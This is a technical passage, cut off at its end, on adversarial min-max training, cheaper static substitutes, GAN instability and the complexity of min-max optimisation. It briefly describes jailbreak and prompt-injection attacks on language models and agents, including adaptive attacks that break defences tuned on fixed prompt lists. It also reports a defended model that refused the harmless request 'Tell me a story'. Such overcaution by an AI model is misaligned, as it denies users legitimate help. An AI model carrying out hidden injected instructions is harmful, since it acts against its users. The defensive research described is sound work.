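# When static substitutes can replace adversarial min-max training

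## Training against an adversary, and what can stand in for it

Adversarial training prepares a machine learning model for the inputs on which it would do worst. Ordinary training shows a model many examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its average error is low. Adversarial training adds an adversary, a second procedure that alters each example, within set limits, to make the model's error as large as possible. The model then learns from the altered example. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, after they found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. They have since applied it to language models, where the adversary searches for prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

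Searching for bad inputs takes a lot of computing, and training the model against an adversary may never converge. Practitioners therefore often replace the adversary with something fixed, such as a penalty term, random noise or a stored set of old attacks. A static substitute is any training term, dataset or rule that replaces the search and doesn't require a new one against the current model. It usually takes far less computing. The amount of protection lost varies widely from case to case, and a careless test can miss the loss entirely.

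### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem, of a type they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an input and y for its correct answer. D is the distribution of pairs (x, y), and E is the average over D. The adversary chooses a change δ from the uncertainty set S, which contains every allowed change, and adds it to the input. L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y.

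In the formula, the max selects the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss for a fixed model and example. E averages these worst losses over the data, and the min selects the parameters θ that make the average as small as possible. Min-max training tries to solve this problem with an inner loop that searches for δ and an outer loop that updates θ.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let the adversary change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their inner loop, called projected gradient descent (PGD), started from a random point within those limits. It then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, moved every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raised the loss, and brought any value outside the limits back within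 them, repeating these three steps seven times. The outer loop then took an ordinary training step on the altered image.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies that last step. If the loss is smooth enough and the inner loop finds the true maximum, the outer loop can use the gradient at that maximum to lower the worst-case loss. Real networks violate both conditions, though Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training. The theorem also shows that a substitute can fail by supplying a δ far from the maximum, because the outer loop is then lowering something other than the worst-case loss.

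A low inner maximum for an example guarantees that no change in S can fool the model on that example. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S, or examples outside the finite training set over which the average is taken. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, blame the second limit for failures in which an adversarially trained language model refuses an elaborate attack but complies when the same request is translated or put in the past tense.

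Image perturbations are one case of a wider pattern. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) writes it as the min over θ of the max over α of f(θ, α), where α is whatever the second player controls. In a generative adversarial network, θ is the parameters of a network that generates images, and α is those of a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The uncertainty set is the set of all discriminators that the second network could become. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, α can be a disturbance to the agent's observations or surroundings, or the policy of an opponent. For a language model under attack, α is text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes an uncertainty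 set of all strings of a given length that an attacker could append to a prompt. The attacker here wants one particular harmful reply rather than any wrong answer, and training teaches the model to prefer a refusal.

### Why the worst case and not the average

A model can perform very well on average and still have no worst-case protection. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinarily trained classifier that labelled 95.01% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. After a 20-step attack on the same photographs, it labelled none correctly. A classifier trained against a seven-step adversary labelled 45.84% correctly under that attack, but its accuracy on untouched photographs was lower, at 87.25%. That loss of everyday accuracy may not be worthwhile where failures do little harm and are easy to undo.

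Safety failures that are rare in testing can still be likely in deployment, and for the gravest harms a single failure is enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day. They assign each query i a probability p_i of eliciting the bad behaviour, so the chance of at least one failure over n queries is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). If every query has a one-in-a-million chance, a test of a thousand queries will show a failure about 0.1% of the time, while a million queries in deployment will produce one about 63% of the time. In practice, the risk varies between queries. Jones and colleagues found that much of it is concentrated in the few most dangerous ones, and that the highest probability among the queries rises predictably as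 the number of queries grows.

That arithmetic applies even when no user has bad intentions. A malicious user can also try again, keep the prompts that came close and improve them. Even without this learning, an attack that works once in a hundred independent tries will succeed at least once in 800 tries more than 99.9% of the time. The average over ordinary traffic gives attack prompts almost no weight because ordinary users seldom write them.

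### Counting the cost

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Each inner step adds another pair of passes, so an update with k inner steps takes k + 1 pairs, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states. Shafahi and colleagues describe this rule as approximate, and their timings support that. Plain training took 780 minutes and seven-step adversarial training took 5,418, a factor of 6.9 compared with the 8 that the rule predicts.

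Part of the discrepancy arises because an attack step takes less compute than a training step. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that a forward pass through a model with N parameters on D tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) takes about 2ND operations. A full training step takes about 6ND. An attack step takes about 4ND because it skips the gradients for the parameters. By these estimates, k attack steps plus one ordinary training step take 1 + 2k/3 times the compute of the training step alone, or about 5.7 times for seven attack steps.

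The outer loop can offset some of the saving. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts the computation for ten attack steps with a loss that compares the model's outputs on clean and attacked images. The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for ordinary training, or nine times the computation. The simple rule, which gives eleven times, counts passes correctly but overstates operations.

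Adversarial training takes much more computation for text, because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount in the direction of a gradient. Xhonneux and colleagues compared R2D2, which searches over actual tokens, with their own method, which shifts the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model). R2D2 needed 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to make one adversarial example, while the embedding attack needed 10 of each. A single update took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack. R2D2 processed four times as many examples per update, so it took about 120 times as long per example.

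In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. For each training example, a second language model proposed 8 candidate injections in plain language, a third scored the results, and the cycle ran 30 times, for a total of 240 tries per example and about 4.6 million across all 19,157 examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors. The team then trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the saved injections, without any new search, in 7 hours on 8 processors. This took less than a fifth of the processor time, although the model was more than three times the size.

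### The substitutes, in order of the search they keep

Every static substitute is attractive because of the gap between those two training runs. The table is ordered from the most search against the current model to the least.

| What supplies the bad cases | Search it keeps | Extra work in each update |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | Many steps or many candidate texts, all tried on the current model | k more passes, or hundreds of model calls |
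| One step | A single gradient of the current model | One more pass |
| A fixed direction | One shift, computed in advance and added to every example | Almost none |
| A stored attack set | The results of an earlier search, often on another model | None beyond the extra data |
| A penalty | No attacks; a formula in the loss discourages sensitivity to change | None to about one more pass |
| Random noise | None; chance picks the change | Almost none |

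The one-step method treats the loss as linear near x. If the adversary may move each coordinate by at most ε, the worst change under that approximation moves every coordinate by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. *Fast is better than free* (2020) lists this method among the earliest forms of adversarial training. It needs a fresh gradient from the current model at every update, so it is not strictly a static substitute. The table includes it because it takes the least computation of the methods that still use the current model.

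Reinforcement learning has an option that spans the table's categories. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes adversaries that are themselves trained policies. They need long training in advance, but then produce each attack with a simple forward pass. If the developer freezes such an adversary, it works much like a stored attack set, except that it can respond to new situations.

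Random noise is the weakest substitute because a typical random change to the input does little harm. When Mądry and colleagues studied the inner maximization problem, they restarted their search from many random points and compared the maxima it reached. Even the points between two maxima had considerably higher loss than a random point in the same set.

The order ranks attacks by how much search goes into finding them, but training on a more thoroughly searched attack does not necessarily give more protection. A stored attack may be the best of 240 tries, while a one-step attack comes from a single try. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks learned to resist those attacks but showed no robustness against PGD.

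### The share of benefit recovered

Comparing substitutes takes a common measure. Let F be the attack success rate: the percentage of test cases in which at least one allowed attempt makes the model fail. The tester measures F for an undefended model, for one trained with the substitute and for one trained against the full adversary, and computes

$$\text{share of benefit recovered} = \frac{F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{static}}}{F_{\text{none}} - F_{\text{adversarial}}}$$

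All three rates must come from the same adaptive attack, one that the tester optimises afresh against each finished model, using the same number of attempts. A share of 0 means the substitute achieved nothing, and a share of 1 means it matched full adversarial training. The share can exceed 1.

In an invented example, an adaptive attack breaks the undefended model on 90% of test prompts, the model with the substitute on 50%, and the adversarially trained model on 10%. The substitute lowers the failure rate by 40 percentage points and adversarial training lowers it by 80, so the substitute achieves a 0.5 share of adversarial training's reduction.

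The results of Shafahi and colleagues can be used to calculate how much of PGD training's benefit another method achieves, although their method keeps some search. It reuses the gradients from ordinary training to update the attack, and trains on each batch of images several times in a row so that the attack has time to build up. Under a 100-step attack, the undefended classifier failed on every image and the one trained with seven-step PGD failed on 54.71%. With two repeats per batch, their method failed on 66.80%, achieving 0.73 of PGD training's reduction in failures. With eight repeats it failed on 53.81%, achieving 1.02 of that reduction, and training took about 780 minutes, roughly as long as plain training.

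A model that refuses every request never fails and earns a perfect score, so the share means little without a test of ordinary usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found excessive refusal in the R2D2 model, which refused the request "Tell me a story". The share is also unreliable when an attack is so strong that it breaks nearly everything. With failure rates of 100%, 99% and 98%, the share is again 0.5, but it rests on a difference of one point.

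A weak attack does more damage, because it makes the substitute look better than it is. In the invented case, suppose the adaptive attack is replaced with a fixed list of old prompts that breaks the undefended model 60% of the time, the substitute 3% and the adversarially trained model 2%. The share is now 57/58, or 0.98, although neither defended model has changed. The list misses the prompts that still break the substitute. Once both defended models score near zero, the numerator and denominator are both close to F_none, so the share is close to 1 however good or bad the substitute is.

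Even an optimised attack can understate a model's failure rate. Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the harmful inputs in place. An attack that relies on gradients then finds few failures, so the tester needs one that doesn't use gradients.

Errors this large occur with real models. Chen and colleagues measured a failure rate of 1.8% on a fixed test and 89.1% under an adaptive attack for a model trained on template injections. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive failure rates of up to 50% for defences that had looked strong on fixed lists.

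## Why the two-player game is unstable

Gradient descent on an ordinary loss settles down if the steps are small enough. With an adversary in the loop it may fail to settle at any step size, even when each player controls a single number. Take f(x, y) = xy, where one player chooses x to make f small and the other chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, because neither player can gain from there by moving alone. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the update is

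$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\, x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them shows that the squared distance from the solution, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every update. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, per update. After 100 updates the players are about 1.64 times as far from the solution as when they started. A smaller step slows the growth but cannot reverse it. Each joint step is at right angles to the line to the solution, so the players circle the solution and drift outwards.

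Shugart and Altschuler (2025) prove in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that every game of this bilinear type fails in the same way whenever the step sizes are constant, never negative, or equal for the two players. If the players take turns instead of moving together, they can end up in a closed loop. Confining x and y to a box bounds the circling but doesn't stop it.

One old remedy is to average all the points the players visit. The average converges if f is convex in x and concave in y, meaning bowl-shaped for the player who minimises and dome-shaped for the one who maximises, with flat stretches allowed. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali et al., 2017) recommends averaging for toy games like this one. Neural network losses have neither shape, and averaging many different networks may not produce a sensible network.

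Shugart and Altschuler stabilise the game by letting each player sometimes step backwards. In the game above, x first takes a normal step while y takes a backward one, and then they swap. The two updates together multiply the distance by 1 − η². With η = 0.1, 100 updates bring the players to about 0.61 of their starting distance. This schedule works only when the gradients are linear, as they are here. A randomised version converges on all smooth convex-concave games, but this class does not include neural networks.

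Ordinary minimisation cannot cycle, because each sufficiently small step lowers the loss, so the path never returns to its start. In a game, one player's step lowers f and the other's raises it, so no single quantity has to fall. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) centres its comparison of the two problems on this difference, and shows a path that returns to its start even though every move benefits the player who makes it.

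### The game inside a generative adversarial network

Researchers met this behaviour on a large scale in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where the generator, with parameters θ, turns random numbers z into an image G(z), and the discriminator, with parameters ψ, gives each image x a score D(x). In the convention of Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, the discriminator maximises, and the generator minimises,

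$$L(\theta,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(D_\psi(G_\theta(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(-D_\psi(x))\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The discriminator raises L by giving generated images high scores and real images low ones. At the ideal solution, the generator reproduces the distribution of real images, so the discriminator cannot distinguish generated images from real ones and gives every image a score of 0.

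Mescheder and colleagues simplified this game enough to solve it by hand. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator's score is D(x) = ψx. The objective is L = f(ψθ) + f(0). Near the solution θ = ψ = 0, L is approximately f′(0)ψθ plus a constant, which is again the game xy, scaled by f′(0) = 1/2.

The Jacobian shows how each player's update direction changes when either parameter moves slightly. At the solution, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

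$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \pm f'(0)\, i$$

The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether a small displacement from the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the real parts are zero. With infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant and the players circle forever. If both players update simultaneously with step size h, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + h²f′(0)²) per update near the solution. When the players took turns updating, Mescheder and colleagues saw stable cycles and no sign of convergence.

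The discriminator's slope ψ causes the instability. While θ is positive, the discriminator makes its slope steeper, which drives θ down towards the real data at 0. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so it carries θ past 0. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and θ overshoots 0 again from the other side. Even if θ starts at 0, no term in L pushes ψ towards 0.

A zero-centred gradient penalty supplies that missing term. It charges the discriminator (γ/2)‖∇D(x)‖², half of γ times the squared slope of its score with respect to the image. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ, so the charge is (γ/2)ψ² and the Jacobian becomes

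$$J_\gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

Any positive γ gives both eigenvalues negative real parts, so small displacements shrink. With γ = 0.3 and steps of 0.1, the swings near the solution fall to about a quarter of their size in 100 simultaneous updates, whereas without the penalty they grow by 13%. At γ = 1 both eigenvalues are −0.5 and the rotation disappears. A heavier penalty slows convergence. At γ = 2 one eigenvalue is only −0.13, and the generator approaches the solution slowly because the discriminator's slope is too flat to move it faster.

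Adding Gaussian noise to both real and generated data also makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative. Earlier researchers had derived the gradient penalty as a local approximation to such noise.

### What the convergence proofs assume

A year earlier, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) had reached a more hopeful result in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. They proved that an ordinary GAN with no penalty converges at an exponential rate if training starts close enough to a good solution. They also showed that convex-concave theory doesn't cover GANs, because it requires the objective to be convex in the generator's parameters, and the objective can be concave in them even with linear networks.

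That theorem doesn't apply to the Dirac-GAN because, as Mescheder and colleagues point out, its proof assumes that the generated and real data occupy the same region near the solution. In the Dirac-GAN, they share no point unless θ is exactly 0. Photographs are closer to this case than to the one the theorem assumes. Very few arrangements of pixels look like a photograph, so real images probably lie close to a thin surface in the space of all images, and a slightly wrong generator produces a surface that misses it. Thickening the surface a little satisfies the theorem's assumption but leaves the eigenvalues very close to the imaginary axis, so training may need impractically small steps.

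The table gives Mescheder and colleagues' results for the general case and for data with a smooth density over the whole space. "No" means the method does not converge in general, although it may on particular problems.

| What the method adds to the game | Converges locally if data fill the space | Converges locally if data lie on a thin surface |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No |
| A cap on the discriminator's slope (Wasserstein GAN) | No | No |
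| A penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 (WGAN-GP) | No | No |
| A penalty that pulls the slope near real data towards a fixed positive value (DRAGAN) | Yes | No |
| Noise on real and generated data | Yes | Yes |
| A penalty on the size of both players' gradients (consensus optimisation) | Yes | Yes |
| A penalty that pulls the slope towards 0 on real data, generated data or both | Yes | Yes |

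The two penalties with a positive target fail when the data lie on thin surfaces, because they keep the discriminator's slope nonzero after the generator has matched the data. That slope pushes the generator away again.

The theorem for the zero-centred penalties guarantees convergence only if training starts near a solution, which a freshly initialised network does not. It also assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, that the discriminator can detect any small deviation from the data, that the solutions form a smooth set, and that the learning rates are small. Mescheder and colleagues therefore tested the penalty on real data. It gave stable training on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, where unpenalised training quickly broke down.

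Practitioners also often give the discriminator a higher learning rate. Let τ be the adversary's learning rate divided by the other player's. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that a solution is stable for all sufficiently large finite τ exactly when it is a strict local min-max point. At such a point, the adversary's reply is a strict local maximum, and the resulting worst-case loss is a strict local minimum for the other player. In one of their examples, where each player controls two numbers, the solution is unstable below τ = 2 and stable above it.

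The unpenalised Dirac-GAN has no such point, because at the solution the value is the same whatever the discriminator does. Its eigenvalues are ±i√τ f′(0), so a faster discriminator only makes the players circle faster. With the penalty, training is stable for every positive τ, and τ affects how fast it converges. For a penalty weight of 0.3, the slowest rate of convergence rises from 0.15 at τ = 1 to 1.2 at τ = 8, then falls to about 1.07 at τ = 16. Fiez and Ratliff saw the same ordering in simulation. Training with τ = 8 still cycled a little but reached the solution sooner than training with τ = 16, which did not cycle at all.

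### Mode collapse

A GAN can also settle on a bad solution. In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Kodali and colleagues describe this as many different random inputs z leading to the same output, to which the discriminator assigns a high probability of being real. For example, a generator might draw convincing sevens but no other digit. An attacker trained against a language model can collapse in the same way, finding only one type of prompt.

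Kodali and colleagues suspected that collapse happens when training reaches a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change even though much better solutions exist. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, they saw the discriminator's slope around some real images rise sharply during collapse. Penalizing that slope made training steadier. These toy experiments show a correlation, so it remains unclear whether steep slopes cause collapse or only accompany it.

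Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, blame the objective itself. The classic loss asks the discriminator to separate real images from generated ones, and a single boundary may be enough to do that. The generator can then lower its loss by moving all its images just past the boundary, wherever that is easiest, and it has no reason to cover the rest of the data. Their alternative, which they took from earlier work, scores each generated image against a real one:

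$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big]$$

The discriminator now has to maintain a boundary near every real image, so leaving out a group of images raises the generator's loss. This paired loss does not stop the circling, and Huang and colleagues prove that without a penalty it too can fail to converge.

They tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common kinds of image. R1 is the zero-centred penalty on real images, and R2 is the same penalty on generated images.

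| Loss | Penalty | Kinds of image produced, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | R1 | Training diverged |
| Paired | R1 | Training diverged |
| Classic | R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

The penalties stopped the divergence, and the paired loss restored the 307 missing kinds of image. With the penalties alone, training would have run smoothly, but the generator would still have left out almost a third of the data.

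R1 alone is sufficient for convergence near the solution with either loss, but this local guarantee doesn't cover early training, when both runs diverged. With the paired loss, no penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 helped. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty on real images barely constrains the discriminator around the generated images, where its slope is used to train the generator. In each failed run, that slope exploded.

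With both penalties and the paired loss, Huang and colleagues could discard the tricks that had kept StyleGAN2, a leading image generator, stable. They also replaced its network design with a newer one. On faces at 256 × 256 pixels, the result scored 2.75 on the Fréchet inception distance, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Most of the gain came from the newer networks. In shorter runs, the new loss alone improved a stripped-down StyleGAN2 only from 12.46 to 11.65, while the new design brought the score to 7.05. They did not test the method on large text-to-image models or on ImageNet above 64 × 64 pixels.

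The fixed penalty in this work supplements the discriminator but does not replace it. The discriminator has about as many parameters as the generator and trains alongside it throughout. The penalty flattens the discriminator's slope but contains no information about what a face looks like, so without the discriminator the generator would have nothing to learn from.

### How hard the general problem is

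A better algorithm may not remove the need for such repairs, because complexity theory shows that no fast algorithm will work for every game unless a widely held belief about computation is false.

Some games have no solution, meaning a point where neither player can gain by moving. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1 and f = (x − y)², the minimising player wants x to match y and the maximising player wants y to be far from x, so one of them can always gain by moving. Daskalakis and colleagues show that even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard, so the problem probably has no fast general method. They therefore study a weaker target, the approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by moving a distance of at most δ. A smooth game always has such a point when δ is small enough relative to ε.

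Finding it is difficult, and the relevant class of problems is called PPAD. The class is defined by a search problem on an enormous set of dots joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each dot and one out of it. A short program lists the neighbours of any dot. One given dot has an arrow out and none in, so it is the end of a line, and the problem is to find another end. Following the arrows will always lead to one, but the line may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can quickly translate into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete.

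In 2020 Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local min-max point is PPAD-complete for smooth objectives. They also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that an algorithm that can only query the objective's value and gradient may need exponentially many queries as the number of variables grows. For an approximate local minimum, the number of queries grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error tolerance.

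Their theorem did not cover adversarial training because it relied on coupled constraints, under which the moves available to one player depend on the other's current choice. Adversarial training has product constraints, meaning that each player chooses from its own fixed set. For example, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8 has the same options whatever the network's parameters are.

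Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues strengthened the theorem in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024). Their hard games use an objective that is quadratic in x and linear in y, and a coupled constraint that keeps y close to x. This constraint makes both players' gradients point in nearly the same direction, so any solution of the game also solves a known PPAD-hard problem. With product constraints, games that are linear in y have efficient algorithms. The coupling therefore makes these games hard, and whether the usual setting for adversarial training is also hard remained open.

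*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closed the gap in February 2026 by proving that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that every variable lies between 0 and 1. The proof combines two hard problems, one about a logical circuit and one like the problem used in the 2024 proof. In any solution of the game, the distances between parts of x and the matching parts of y represent the values in the circuit. If these distances are consistent, they solve the circuit problem. Otherwise, some part of x is close to the matching part of y when the two should be apart, and that part of x solves the other problem.

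Two further results followed within the year. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) extends the unconditional bound on the number of questions to product constraints. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) covers games as small as xy, where each player controls one number. It proves that these games are hard for CLS, a subclass of PPAD, and that a deterministic algorithm needs a number of questions that grows at least as fast as 1/√ε, so the minimum rises tenfold for every two extra decimal places of accuracy.

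Bernasconi and Castiglioni's hardness theorem concerns worst-case games, and the ones they construct contain entire logical circuits. Nobody has shown that the games in real training runs contain anything similar, so the theorem does not establish that hardness is a fundamental reason for the trouble practitioners have with GANs and adversarial training, as they present it. A game can also be unstable without being hard to solve. The Dirac-GAN's solution is obvious, yet plain gradient steps never reach it. The update rule causes this instability, and adding a one-term penalty removes it.

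Unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, no penalty, learning-rate ratio or optimiser can quickly bring every smooth game to a local min-max point, so a method that stabilises one kind of game may not stabilise another. But a developer may not need such a point. Adversarial training is useful if it produces a model with a low worst-case loss, even if the parameters are still changing.

### When the inner problem is easy

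The game becomes much easier if the adversary always finds its best reply. The value at x is then φ(x), the maximum of f(x, y) over all y that the adversary may choose. Training only has to minimise φ, a single function of x, so the circling goes away. In the game xy with y between −1 and 1, the best reply is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative, so φ(x) = |x|. Gradient descent on φ with steps of 0.1 moves straight towards 0 and then oscillates within 0.1 of it.

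The hopping remains because the best reply jumps from one extreme to the other as x crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues found this jump in the Wasserstein GAN, which caps the discriminator's slope. Training converges if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, but generally not if it gets only a fixed number of updates per step, because it then cannot reach its new optimum in time after the jump.

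A penalty on the adversary removes the jump by making the inner problem strictly concave, so its single maximum moves smoothly as x changes. With the penalty (γ/2)y², the adversary maximises xy − (γ/2)y². Its best reply is y = x/γ, which shrinks to 0 as x approaches 0, and φ(x) = x²/(2γ) is a smooth parabola. The gradient penalty has the same effect in the Dirac-GAN near its solution. More generally, if the inner problem is concave and each player's constraints don't depend on the other's choice, known algorithms find an ε-approximate solution using a number of queries polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε, even if the outer problem is not convex.

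The inner problem of a deep network is not concave, but a developer can still try to solve it well. The seven-step image attack of Mądry and colleagues starts over on each batch and searches while the network's parameters are fixed. A GAN's discriminator keeps its parameters from one update to the next and usually takes one step for each step of the generator. This difference probably explains much of why adversarial training on images is steadier than GAN training, though the inner search requires extra computation. Many trained adversaries in control tasks and trained attackers of language models are updated the way a discriminator is, and the instability returns.

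Replacing the adversary with something fixed also makes training stable and takes almost no extra computation, but the result depends on the replacement. Suppose x and y both range from −1 to 1, and training holds y at 1, as if it reused one stored attack. The loss xy is then x, and gradient descent converges to x = −1. An adversary who can choose again will then pick y = −1 and cause a loss of 1, the highest possible in this game. Drawing y at random with an average of 0 makes the expected loss 0 for every x, which gives training no direction. A fixed penalty of |x| leads to the correct answer, x = 0, because |x| is the highest loss an adversary could cause at each x.

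## When a penalty equals the worst case, and how the equality breaks

In the game xy, a fixed penalty of |x| could replace the adversary because the adversary's best reply has a simple formula. The best attack on a linear classifier also has a simple formula, so training can account for it exactly without a search. The best attack on a neural network has no such formula, so a penalty can only approximate the worst case, and the error grows with the size of the change the adversary may make.

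### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate x_i by a weight w_i and adds the results to get a score, w·x. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct label, the margin y w·x is positive when the prediction is right.

Suppose the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε. A change δ alters the margin by the sum of the terms y w_i δ_i. The adversary can choose each δ_i separately, so it sets δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i), which makes every term equal to −ε|w_i|, the lowest value it can have. The worst margin is therefore

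$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le \varepsilon}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1=\sum_i |w_i|$$

With w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 6 and the attack lowers every margin by 0.6. The input x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) with label +1 has a margin of 1.5. The adversary subtracts 0.1 from the first and third coordinates and adds 0.1 to the second, leaving a margin of 0.9. An input with a margin of 0.4 would end at −0.2, and the classifier would get it wrong.

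A different limit on δ leads to a different norm of w. If the adversary may move the input by a Euclidean distance of ε, its best attack points directly against w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂, which is 0.37 in this example. In general, the best attack lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm ‖w‖_*, the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size 1.

Most losses for classifiers fall as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is the loss at the lowest margin, ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖_*). Training on this expression is exact adversarial training and takes almost no extra computation. The penalty has to stay inside the loss, but practitioners usually add it outside, as ℓ(y w·x) + ε‖w‖_*, which can give a different value. For example, the hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin exceeds 1. At a margin of 0.9, an attack that lowers the margin by 0.6 raises the hinge loss from 0.1 to 0.7,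 the same increase that the outside penalty adds. At a margin of 5, the same attack leaves the loss at zero, but the outside penalty still adds 0.6.

### One budget for the whole training set

The support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus an outside penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty equals the worst case under two conditions. The adversary must have a single budget c to share among all the training examples, and no linear classifier may be able to separate the two classes without mistakes. Then, for every w and every constant b added to the score,

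$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i \max\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),\,0\big] \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big]$$

Since the classes overlap, every classifier misclassifies at least one example. The hinge loss on that example is already above zero, so it rises by the full c‖w‖_* if the adversary uses its whole budget on it. No other way of dividing the budget raises the total loss more, because an example's loss can rise by at most ‖w‖_* times the amount of budget used on it.

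If a classifier separates the classes, the penalty is only an upper bound on the loss an attack can add. Suppose there are two examples with margins of 3 and 4, ‖w‖_* is 1 and c is 1. No attack can bring either margin below 2, so the hinge loss stays at zero while the penalty is 1. Xu and colleagues note that the classes become separable with some widely used kernels, which map the inputs into a much larger space before classification. With a Gaussian kernel, they are always separable.

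A shared budget also describes a much weaker adversary than the one in image training, which may change every image by the full ε. To cover every attack possible under a shared budget of c, per-example limits must allow a disturbance of c on each of the m examples. The total disturbance can then reach mc, and the penalty may need a coefficient that large. Xu and colleagues consider this overly conservative for ordinary noise, which seldom pushes every example in its worst direction at once. But an attacker can do so by optimising each input it submits. A norm penalty tuned for accuracy on clean data may therefore be far too small to protect against attacks.

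### From examples to distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) gives the adversary a different choice. It picks the distribution from which the examples come, within some distance of the training data. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the cost of the cheapest plan for moving probability from one distribution to the other:

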